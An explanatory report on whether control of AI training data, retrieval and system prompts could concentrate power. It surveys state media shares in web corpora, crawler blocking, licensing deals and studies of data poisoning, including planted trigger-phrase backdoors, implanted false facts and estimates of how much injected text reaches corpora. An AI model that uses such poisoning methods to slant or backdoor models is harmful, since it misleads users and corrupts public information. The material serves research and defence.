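# Concentration of power through control of information inputs to AI systems

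## What AI systems learn from and who controls it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draws its information from text that others wrote, most of it from the web. Input control is the ability to decide, or strongly influence, which text a developer trains the model on, which text the model looks up before it answers, and which instructions it runs under. Governments, publishers, web archives and AI companies all have some of this control. It is still unclear whether it could help a small group gain power that nobody else can check.

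In a study of American chatbots, researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. When asked in English, it said that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'" (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, chose the difference. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the findings do not show that AI companies wanted to please foreign governments, or that those governments had chatbots in mind when they took control of their media. She and her co-authors think the difference arises because much of the political text online in Chinese comes from a press that the state scripts or censors, and models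 that learn Chinese from the web learn from that text too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *State media control influences large language models*, and in their *Model Audit* they found the same tilt in every newer commercial model they tested.

### From a web page to an answer

Text passes through six stages to reach a chatbot's answer. Four happen before anyone uses the model and two happen when someone uses it, and different people make the decisions at each stage.

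Collecting training data starts with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their content. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a free public archive that by February 2024 held text from more than 250 billion pages. Each month the foundation that runs it draws a roughly random sample of addresses from a much larger list, and its crawler fetches those pages without following the links on them. Waight and colleagues report that engineers built the list over a decade from the addresses of a defunct search engine called Blekko, from site maps, and from crawls of domains they already knew. The archive's staff therefore decide which addresses can be sampled. Before that, publishers decide whether to put a page online, whether to charge for it, and whether to turn crawlers away, within the limits that governments set through law and censorship on what they may print.

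A raw crawl is full of duplicates, advertising and junk. Developers, or the researchers who prepare public datasets for them, use programs to remove much of this, and the rest becomes the training corpus. Each filtering rule affects whose text survives and how often it appears. FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, so an article that stays online for years can appear many times. Presumably nobody wrote this rule with state media in mind, but it affects how often their articles appear. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Removing repeats across crawls would have reduced the count to 58 million.

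In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text of the corpus piece by piece. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the numbers that make up the model. For a large commercial model this takes months and millions of dollars of computing, so few organizations do it, and they decide how much text from each language and source to include and in what order. The order matters because later text probably affects the model more than earlier text. The finished model does not store the corpus as a set of labeled documents, though it can reproduce some phrases that recurred often, usually with no record of where they came from. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," the sociologist Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the study, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

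After pretraining, a model can only continue a text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it replies in a set manner and declines certain requests. The developer writes or buys the sample conversations and decides what the raters should reward. A government can intervene here too, by making rules about what the finished product may say to the public.

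AI systems also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. The developer may be the company that trained the model or another company that built a product on it. A new system prompt takes effect without any change to the model, so adding a few sentences can alter replies to everyone on the same day.

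The last stage is retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches documents, often through a web search, and reads them before it answers. Retrieval lets a chatbot use pages published after the developer finished collecting training data, even pages published the same day. The developer decides when the system should search and which search engine it uses, and the search engine ranks the results. Publishers can block the programs that fetch pages for answers, which is a separate decision from blocking the crawlers that collect pages for training.

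### Control of inputs and control of the model

Most public debate about political bias in AI has focused on who owns a model or which state regulates it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, critics pointed to the Chinese government's authority over the company. Elon Musk's company xAI drew similar complaints when it acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot, Grok, had steered replies toward one political topic. Owners can steer a model's replies because they control filtering, post-training and the system prompt, and regulators can influence the same stages by giving owners orders.

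An outsider, such as a ministry that scripts newspaper articles, can influence OpenAI's models through their inputs without owning a stake in the company, having jurisdiction over it, or even having heard of it. But its control is less precise than the developer's. The ministry cannot see which pages the developer kept, choose which questions its text will affect, or stop the developer from training the effect away later. Ownership and input control also overlap, because a developer chooses text when it filters a corpus or writes a system prompt. The distinction matters mainly for people who have no control over the company.

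The content rules that apply to a model don't always predict the slant of its answers. Companies in China have to follow content rules on political topics, yet the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered with a plain yes when Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked whether China violates human rights. American models may carry some of Beijing's censorship even though Beijing does not regulate them, according to research reviewed in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

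Comparing a system's answers across languages is a rough way to tell whether a slant comes from web text or from the developer or its regulator. A slant that comes from web text should be strongest in the language of that text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the systems in the *Model Audit*, showed only a small gap between Chinese and English, because its English answers about China were already strongly favorable to the government. That looks more like a decision by the developer or its regulator, but it isn't proof, because training on text in one language can also affect answers in others.

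### Adding, removing and choosing text

People exercise input control by adding text, by removing or withholding it, and by choosing among the text that already exists.

One way to influence what AI systems learn is to add text to the web. The Chinese government sends scripts to newspapers, including commercial ones. The papers print them, and other sites copy the phrasing until it appears on pages with no visible tie to the state. A cruder example is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that some of the network's pages are in Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues think that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could have similar effects if they publish enough text with consistent wording.

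A state can shape training data by suppressing text so that crawlers never find it. Russian law, for instance, all but criminalizes public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one developer prepared its training data, notes that Russian-language pages on the subject mostly share one viewpoint because the law has suppressed the others, whatever Russians at large may think. Removal is harder to study than addition because an auditor can count the scripted articles in a corpus but not the articles that nobody dared to publish. Estimates based only on added text will therefore tend to understate a censoring state's effect on a corpus.

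Publishers withhold text for ordinary commercial reasons, which also shifts the balance of sources available to AI systems. From late 2024, pages from editorially independent public media fell several-fold in the English-language crawls that Li and colleagues examined, while pages from state-controlled outlets fell much less. They attribute this to publishers opting out of crawlers. Something similar happens at retrieval. According to *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳威睿, 2026), a news report on a study for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, eight Japanese government sites, including those of the foreign and defense ministries, block AI systems that try to fetch pages for an answer. China's foreign ministry leaves its site open. A chatbot answering a question about a dispute between the two countries may therefore have easier access to the Chinese foreign ministry's case than to its Japanese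 counterpart's.

Archives that sample web addresses, developers that set filters, and search engines that rank pages choose which text from the web reaches a model. These organizations are far fewer than the publishers, and each of their decisions affects everyone's text. They can partly counteract the other two kinds of control. The TildeOpen developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their corpus, but no filter can restore what Russian law kept off the web. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher whom Tang interviewed, suggested that developers should at least avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. In his view, AI systems inherit "inequalities in who has the power to produce and suppress information at scale."

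An effect on a model's answers is deliberate if someone set out to cause it. DFRLab thinks changing models' answers is almost certainly the purpose of the Pravda network. An effect is incidental if it results from control that someone exercises for other reasons, such as censorship aimed at a home audience, or if nobody planned it.

### From text to power

Concentration of power here means that decision-making ability shifts to a small group that others can no longer check or remove. Influence over what people read is common and does not by itself amount to this. A newspaper with ten million readers has influence, but its readers can stop reading it, its rivals can dispute what it prints, and the officials it supports can lose the next election.

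Power is already unevenly distributed, and advanced AI could make it more concentrated, according to Hadshar (2025). *Extreme power concentration* notes that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but also that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. An interview with Hadshar from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, includes a scenario in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears. Hadshar calls one part of this epistemic interference, meaning the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest. As the interviewer, Qureshi, summarizes it, people who cannot see what is happening are in a poor position to resist a power grab.

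For control of text to end in concentrated power, five things have to be true in turn:

1. Someone controls a body of text.
2. The text, or the gap left by its removal, shows in a training corpus or in search results.
3. A model's answers change as a result.
4. People who rely on those answers change their beliefs or decisions.
5. Those changes move power to a small group and keep it there.

Each link can fail. Control over text is weak in a language that many countries share, because no single government can script or silence all of its publishers. Where control is strong, the text may still miss the corpus, if the monthly sample passes it over or a filter discards it, or it may arrive and drown. Russian and Chinese state outlets publish enormously, yet in the multilingual corpus that Li and colleagues audited, state media accounted for only 1.0 percent of the pages in Russian and 0.2 percent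 of those in Chinese. (The count covers the outlets' own sites and leaves out copies elsewhere.)

Text in the corpus may also have no visible effect on a model's answers, because other sources can outweigh it and post-training can hide its influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that a company could probably erase the gap between ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers by translating every question behind the scenes, but they add that this would not fix the underlying problem.

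People who get a slanted answer may distrust it, check it, or not care. In a sample of real political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, Waight and colleagues found that half were for help producing school essays and work documents, and only 30 percent were for information or an opinion. It is not known whether a student absorbs the slant of an essay produced this way, but the essay may still pass the slant on to other people.

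The least clear step is how changing people's beliefs would concentrate power. Opinions can change a great deal without anyone gaining control of an office or army, and rival governments may push the same chatbot in opposite directions. A state that already censors its press might gain little at home from a chatbot that agrees with it. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article, Hadshar wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen concretely or how anyone might stop it. She hoped she had missed existing work, but thought it more likely that there isn't much.

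## Which web pages reach a training corpus

Most of the text on the web never becomes training data. Between crawling and filtering, an extraction program separates each page's text from the surrounding code, and text can be lost at all three stages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much gets through. They took the case of an outsider who owns no website and adds text to other people's pages, for example in the comments under an article, and wrote the chance of success as a product:

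P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(include) is the chance that text someone tries to add to a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in the finished corpus. P(injectable) is the chance that the page accepts text from outsiders, P(captured) is the chance that the extraction program keeps the added text, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Each factor is calculated only over pages that passed the earlier stages, so multiplying them is valid even if, for example, pages with comments fail the filters unusually often.

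### Comments, advertisements and a publisher's own pages

Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. They worked only with saved copies of pages, replacing the existing comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words and running the copies through the extraction program and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. The extraction program kept 71.9 percent of the test comments.

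The filters removed far more, leaving only 5.5 percent of the pages. Rule-based checks on features such as page length, repetition and blocklisted addresses kept 28.8 percent. An English-language filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1 percent of the remainder. The whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 percent.

Someone who added text to every crawled page with a comment section would reach 0.13 percent of crawled pages. That is an upper limit, but it is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of the documents in Dolma 3, and earlier research on tampering with training data had concentrated on sources like Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering.

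The content of a comment seems to have little effect on whether it passes the filters, because they score whole pages. Of the pages with the test text, 5.5 percent passed, compared with 7.2 percent of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. Rewording the test comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not make them significantly more likely to pass either.

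Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes most gibberish but is a poor defense against opinions. In a test on 300 documents, a claim that one company was better than a rival survived the rewriting 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for strings of random characters.

These estimates come from one set of filters and use Common Crawl as a proxy for the private crawlers of large AI companies, which may behave differently. Some sites also have protections against unwanted comments, and these protections don't show in a saved page, so the first factor may be too high.

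The same formula gives practically zero for advertisements, although advertisers can place text on an enormous number of pages. An ad network usually fills its slot with a script that runs when a reader's browser opens the page, but Common Crawl saves the page's code without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that 92.9 percent were empty containers and none held a text ad. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which runs scripts. Most slots filled, but three quarters of them held frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. The little text that appeared in the page itself was Google's automatic topic links or stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

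The first factor doesn't apply to a publisher with its own website, because it needs nobody's permission to put text on its pages. If the other two figures for comments applied unchanged, its chance per crawled page would be about 4 percent, roughly thirty times higher than a comment's. The real figure is probably higher, since extraction programs aim to keep a page's main text and tend to discard comments. But the formula covers only pages that a crawler has already fetched, and a new site must first be crawled.

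### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's archive up to November 2024 contained 37 articles from the English-language site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, according to DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. A year later, it contained roughly 40,000. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the network set up the site. The site's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, allows them in, and its sitemap lists pages for them to collect. Even so, the site has been adding pages much faster than Common Crawl has been archiving them.

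Each monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if a single crawl contained all 40,000, they would make up 0.002 percent of it. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that they will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. For its tests, DFRLab used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network had published most of its text.

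DFRLab tested older material by giving the opening sentence of a known article to a version of Llama that had only been pretrained, to see whether it would produce the rest. One such article, published by the Russian state outlet RT in January 2023, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word.

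The result was different for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages of its site "Reliable Russian News" during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or Llama may have been trained on each one too few times to memorize it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it only detects text that a model can recite.

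Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. It failed for the same reason as the advertisements. Its sites load their articles with a script, so Common Crawl archived the pages without the article text. This kept the articles out without anyone at Common Crawl or Meta having to recognize Glassbridge as propaganda. The sites also carry paid press releases, which are ordinary text, and Llama could reproduce one of them, an announcement by the state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. Press releases tend to appear on many sites at once, so Llama may have learned it from somewhere else. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly and "often by chance."

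### How much text comes from state media

Governments publish through covert networks and, more openly, through state and public media. Li and colleagues counted the second kind. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control, found the outlets' web addresses, and pulled every matching page out of FineWeb and its multilingual companion. This gave them the 118 million articles, from 136 countries and in 114 languages. They then sorted the outlets into controlled and independent ones, with the BBC typical of the independent ones.

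In the English crawls of 2013, 39 percent of state media pages came from controlled outlets. By mid-2025, 93 percent did.

The 93 percent figure counts pages from outlets the database classes as controlled, whether or not they are propaganda. The controlled group includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and large numbers of pages from Singapore and South Africa, while China ranks only tenth among countries by number of English pages. Li and colleagues make no judgment about how accurate any outlet is. They also applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from the independent group to the controlled one. American outlets account for more English pages than any other country's, so the relabeling affects the result, but the controlled share still rises with the 2022 labels,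 from 33 to 82 percent.

The bigger qualification is that state media as a whole became rarer. It fell from 0.36 percent of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares of the two groups shows where the change happened:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |
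| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |

Controlled outlets hold about the same small part of the English corpus as they did twelve years earlier. What changed is that the independent public broadcasters almost vanished from it. (With the 2022 labels they fall less far, from about 0.24 to 0.03 percent.)

The controlled share first jumped in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent pages held steady. Li and colleagues attribute the later jump to independent publishers' opt-outs. The controlled share was about 70 percent in the last crawl of 2023 and 81 percent in the next one, so this later jump seems to have begun before late 2024.

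State media makes up much more of the text in small languages. It supplies 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. The shares for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7 percent) and Māori (6.8 percent) come entirely from independent public broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean government control. For Uyghur, 58.5 percent of the state media pages come from outlets that the database lists as controlled, and the rest have no label.

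These percentages are based on small page counts. The corpus has only about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so the state media portion is around 30,000 pages. That is fewer than the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, where they are a tiny share of billions. A ministry could supply a fifth of the training text in a small language with the output of one busy newsroom, provided its pages passed the filters.

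A government can also outweigh its opponent in a dispute by publishing more in English. Li and colleagues analyzed 215,984 distinct English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian-controlled ones. On most topics related to Crimea, 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements they extracted came from the Russian side. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. This count leaves out private media, though, and many private outlets in other countries also call it annexation. Li and colleagues did not calculate state media's share of all news text, which would better indicate its weight on a question like this one.

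### Censorship, paywalls and blocked crawlers

Censorship limits what is on the web before any crawler collects it. The state media figures above are only weak evidence of its extent, because a high state share in Belarusian could mean that the state publishes a lot, that others publish little, or both.

When a crawler without a subscription visits a paywalled article, it usually gets only a headline and a few sentences. Li and colleagues point out that state outlets often have no paywall, since a government that wants readers has little reason to charge them, so their articles are available in full.

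Researchers have measured blocking much more thoroughly, because robots.txt files are public. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of them completely blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited, a quarter blocked GPTBot.

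News sites block AI crawlers more than most other sites do, and those with high ratings for factual reporting block them the most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings of 3,668 news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning. They found that 55.4 percent of outlets with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4 percent of those with mixed ratings and 3.7 percent of those with low ones. Politically neutral outlets blocked it more often (58 percent) than left-leaning (19.6 percent) or right-leaning ones (4.1 percent).

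*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found much the same gap. Of the reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60 percent disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23 percent of the reputable sites had done so. The two studies are not fully independent because both used Media Bias/Fact Check to decide which outlets are reliable.

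Counts from 2026 show a similar pattern for newspapers. *State of Web Access 2026*, from Zyte, a company that sells web scraping services, found that 51 of 100 newspaper sites blocked GPTBot and the same number blocked Common Crawl. The figures are higher among the largest news sites. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of worlds biggest news websites now block AI training* reports a count by the marketing company BuzzStream in which 81 percent of leading American sites and 77 percent of leading British ones blocked at least one training crawler. According to Search Engine Journal, 75 percent of the sites in that count blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than blocked any other. Publishers are somewhat more willing to appear in AI search. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, a review of large publishers by the consultancy FT Strategies, found that 39 fully blocked GPTBot and 16 fully blocked OpenAI's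 search crawler.

It is less certain whether all this has changed what models learn. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases and found that text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent of the total, while text from sites with strongly partisan audiences grew from 27.7 to 31 percent. They do not claim that blocking caused these changes. However, they also found that the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

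Blocking also has no effect on pages that a crawler collected earlier. More than 20 percent of the text gathered before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages, comes from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages. A developer who trains on both old and new crawls still gets that text, but little of what those sites have published since. Reliable reporting in the corpus would then be older than unreliable reporting, which could matter a good deal for recent wars and elections.

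Obeying robots.txt is also voluntary. Studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obey it. But many publishers state their objections only in their terms of service, which crawlers don't read. In an audit of C4, another corpus made from Common Crawl, robots.txt files restricted about 5 percent of the text and terms of service restricted 45 percent. The corpora therefore contain much of what publishers would like to withhold.

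### Who decides to block

EU law allows developers to copy web pages that they can lawfully access unless the rightholder objects in a machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to respect such objections. These rules rest on the plausible assumption that a site's owner decides whether to block AI crawlers.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Only 0.7 to 3.8 percent of the sites opted out of AI training, depending on the country. Of these opt-outs, 15 to 78 percent were default settings that a web hosting company or online shop platform had chosen for its customers.

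The clearest case is Shoptet, a platform that many Czech and Slovak shops run on. In August or September 2026, a line refusing AI training appeared in its shops' robots.txt files, apparently through a single software update. That line accounts for about three quarters of the opt-outs Lawenda found in the Czech Republic, and without it, the opt-out rate there would fall from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. Owners can change the setting, but defaults of this kind remained active on 60 to 95 percent of sites, depending on the company. Where owners had to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1 percent did. Whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision is still an open legal question.

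The same mechanism that affects online shops also affects publishers, whose pages have more to do with political power. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced in July 2026 that from 15 September it would block training crawlers by default on pages that carry advertising, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026). Advertising pays for much independent journalism but little state media, so such a default would probably keep more independent journalism than state media out of training corpora. By late September, 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026).

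Lawenda also found that many studies of blocking tend to report too little of it, because they take their list of websites from Common Crawl, which rarely contains sites that block its crawler. A random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains showed that a list made this way misses about a third of the opt-outs.

### Licences

A publisher that blocks crawlers can still sell its text. In May 2024 News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal* and the London *Times*, signed the largest such deal on record, with OpenAI. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by the public relations trade site Everything-PR, gives the deal's reported value as more than $250 million over five years. By late November 2026 the list included more than 40 deals, but for most of them the two sides had not both confirmed the terms.

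Only some licences cover training. Digiday describes the January 2025 agreement between the news site Axios and OpenAI as letting ChatGPT use Axios articles to answer questions. Apple's offer to more than 20 news organizations in November 2026 concerns its assistant Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. In contrast, the *New York Times* gave Amazon access to its articles for training language models in May 2025, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Meta signed seven agreements at the end of 2025, including with CNN, Fox News and USA Today's parent company, and Digiday reported that their content would go into its Llama models. Anthropic had long argued that the law let it train on such text without paying. It made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press,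 in November 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*.

These deals can give one developer text that its competitors can't collect. In 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and Germany's *Bild*, allowed OpenAI's crawlers in their robots.txt files but explicitly refused those of other AI companies. The contracts may not be exclusive. After licensing its papers to OpenAI, News Corp sold the same papers' content to Meta, for about $50 million a year according to Playwire, an advertising technology company. Any developer could in principle buy access on similar terms, but few can afford it.

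Publishers don't have equal access to licensing deals. Even a large regional paper may find no buyer, because OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to an interview by the Reuters Institute. A publisher without a deal can still block AI crawlers, but it may lose traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared publishers' traffic before and after they blocked the crawlers and found that large publishers lost visitors.

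The developers who depend most on free crawls, such as universities and smaller companies, can't afford licences that cost tens of millions of dollars, so the loss of independent news affects them most directly. The measurements of FineWeb apply better to them than to OpenAI or Meta, whose full training corpora are secret. State outlets such as RT remain free to everyone, including developers that can't pay for the *Wall Street Journal*.

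## How much text it takes to change a model's answers

Each adjustment in pretraining slightly raises the probability that the model will predict, in similar contexts, the token (a word or part of a word) that came next in the training text. A single page rarely changes much. When thousands of pages contain the same claim, the adjustments add up, unless other pages complete the same sentence differently and lower the probability again.

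A simplified case shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a sentence about who owns a disputed island ends with country A in a documents and with country B in b documents, and the model has nothing else to go on. If p is the probability that the model gives to country B, the average error that training tries to reduce is

−[a log(1 − p) + b log p] / (a + b)

This is smallest when p = b / (a + b), so the model ends up naming country B about as often as the corpus does. The size of the rest of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula. If 50 documents name country A, 51 that name country B are enough to make B the more probable answer. On a subject where 100,000 documents give the same answer, it would take more than 100,000 to make a different answer more probable.

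In real training, however, a model may learn nothing from a handful of documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and did badly when there were few. So it takes less text to dominate a rare subject, but there must still be enough for the model to learn from.

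Graf and colleagues point out that small languages should be easier to influence for the same reason. But a multilingual model also learns from text in its other languages, which may limit the effect.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that mixed true and false statements about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half were false, and passed 55 percent when 90 percent or more were false. Models often preferred the right answer for a long stretch of training and then suddenly switched. The false answers only partly carried over to other languages.

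Answers about well-known facts shifted more than answers about specialized ones, which goes against the argument about rare subjects. But each fact received the same amount of new text, and the new text covered nothing else. The experiment therefore left out most of the text that would compete with a false claim about a well-known subject in a full corpus.

### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

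Earlier research usually measured planted text as a share of the corpus. This made large models look safe, since even 0.1 percent of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the share is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each corpus. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

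Souly and colleagues tried to make models write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size they tested. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The result was similar when they planted triggered examples in post-training data. The number of planted examples determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

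The formula above suggests why the number of planted documents mattered so much. No ordinary page contains the trigger phrase, so enlarging the corpus adds nothing that competes with those documents.

Planting a political opinion in a model is very different from planting a hidden trigger. Thousands of other pages may discuss the same subject, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The opinion also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, worded in many ways, from users who will never type a secret phrase. The nearest political equivalent to a trigger would be a name or slogan that hardly anyone else uses. Hidden triggers are more relevant to secret loyalties (undisclosed dispositions to advance one actor's interests) than to public opinion.

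Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The share of bad text does matter for some kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish or unexpected French into pretraining text and modeled the general damage as a function of the share of bad tokens. A model's sensitivity depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

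### False facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied claims closer to ordinary ones. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all assumed the fact was true. They then trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

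The experiments used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically learned the false facts somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, it usually gave the false answer when the fact was plausible, such as an invented report about a golfer's career. Absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, needed more documents and were easier to undo. The probability the model assigned to a false answer before training predicted fairly well how thoroughly it would learn the fact.

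The model mostly kept to the more plausible facts when told that its training had included something false, and through four rounds of debate with another model. When Slocum and colleagues put the facts in the prompt instead, the model often gave them up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave up the facts when challenged repeatedly.

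The reputation of the cited source made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Greater variety among the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the false fact to related problems. A government that scripts the same story for many newspapers produces articles that are consistent and direct. But if most of them are near copies, they may affect the model's answers about the story itself more than its answers about related topics.

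These numbers probably understate what an outsider would need. Slocum and colleagues trained a model that had already gone through post-training, and half of the new documents were about the fact. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and post-training would come afterwards. The researchers also implanted isolated facts and did not test opinions about what is good or right.

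Getting the documents into a corpus is also difficult. At the 0.13 percent inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, someone would have to try to comment on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and on 7.7 million to place 10,000. A comment is also far shorter than a 500-token document. A publisher with its own site has better odds. If only 4 percent of the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl passed a developer's filters, 1,600 would remain, but those cover many different subjects.

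### Brand preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues tested whether text planted in pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. They wrote short exchanges that favored one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and mixed them into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then post-trained the models on ordinary sample conversations that contained none of the planted text.

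They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A score of 50 percent means no overall preference, and clean models, trained without planted text, scored between 51 and 57 percent. The table gives the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.001 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens.

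| Parameters | 0.001%, before post-training | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, before post-training | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
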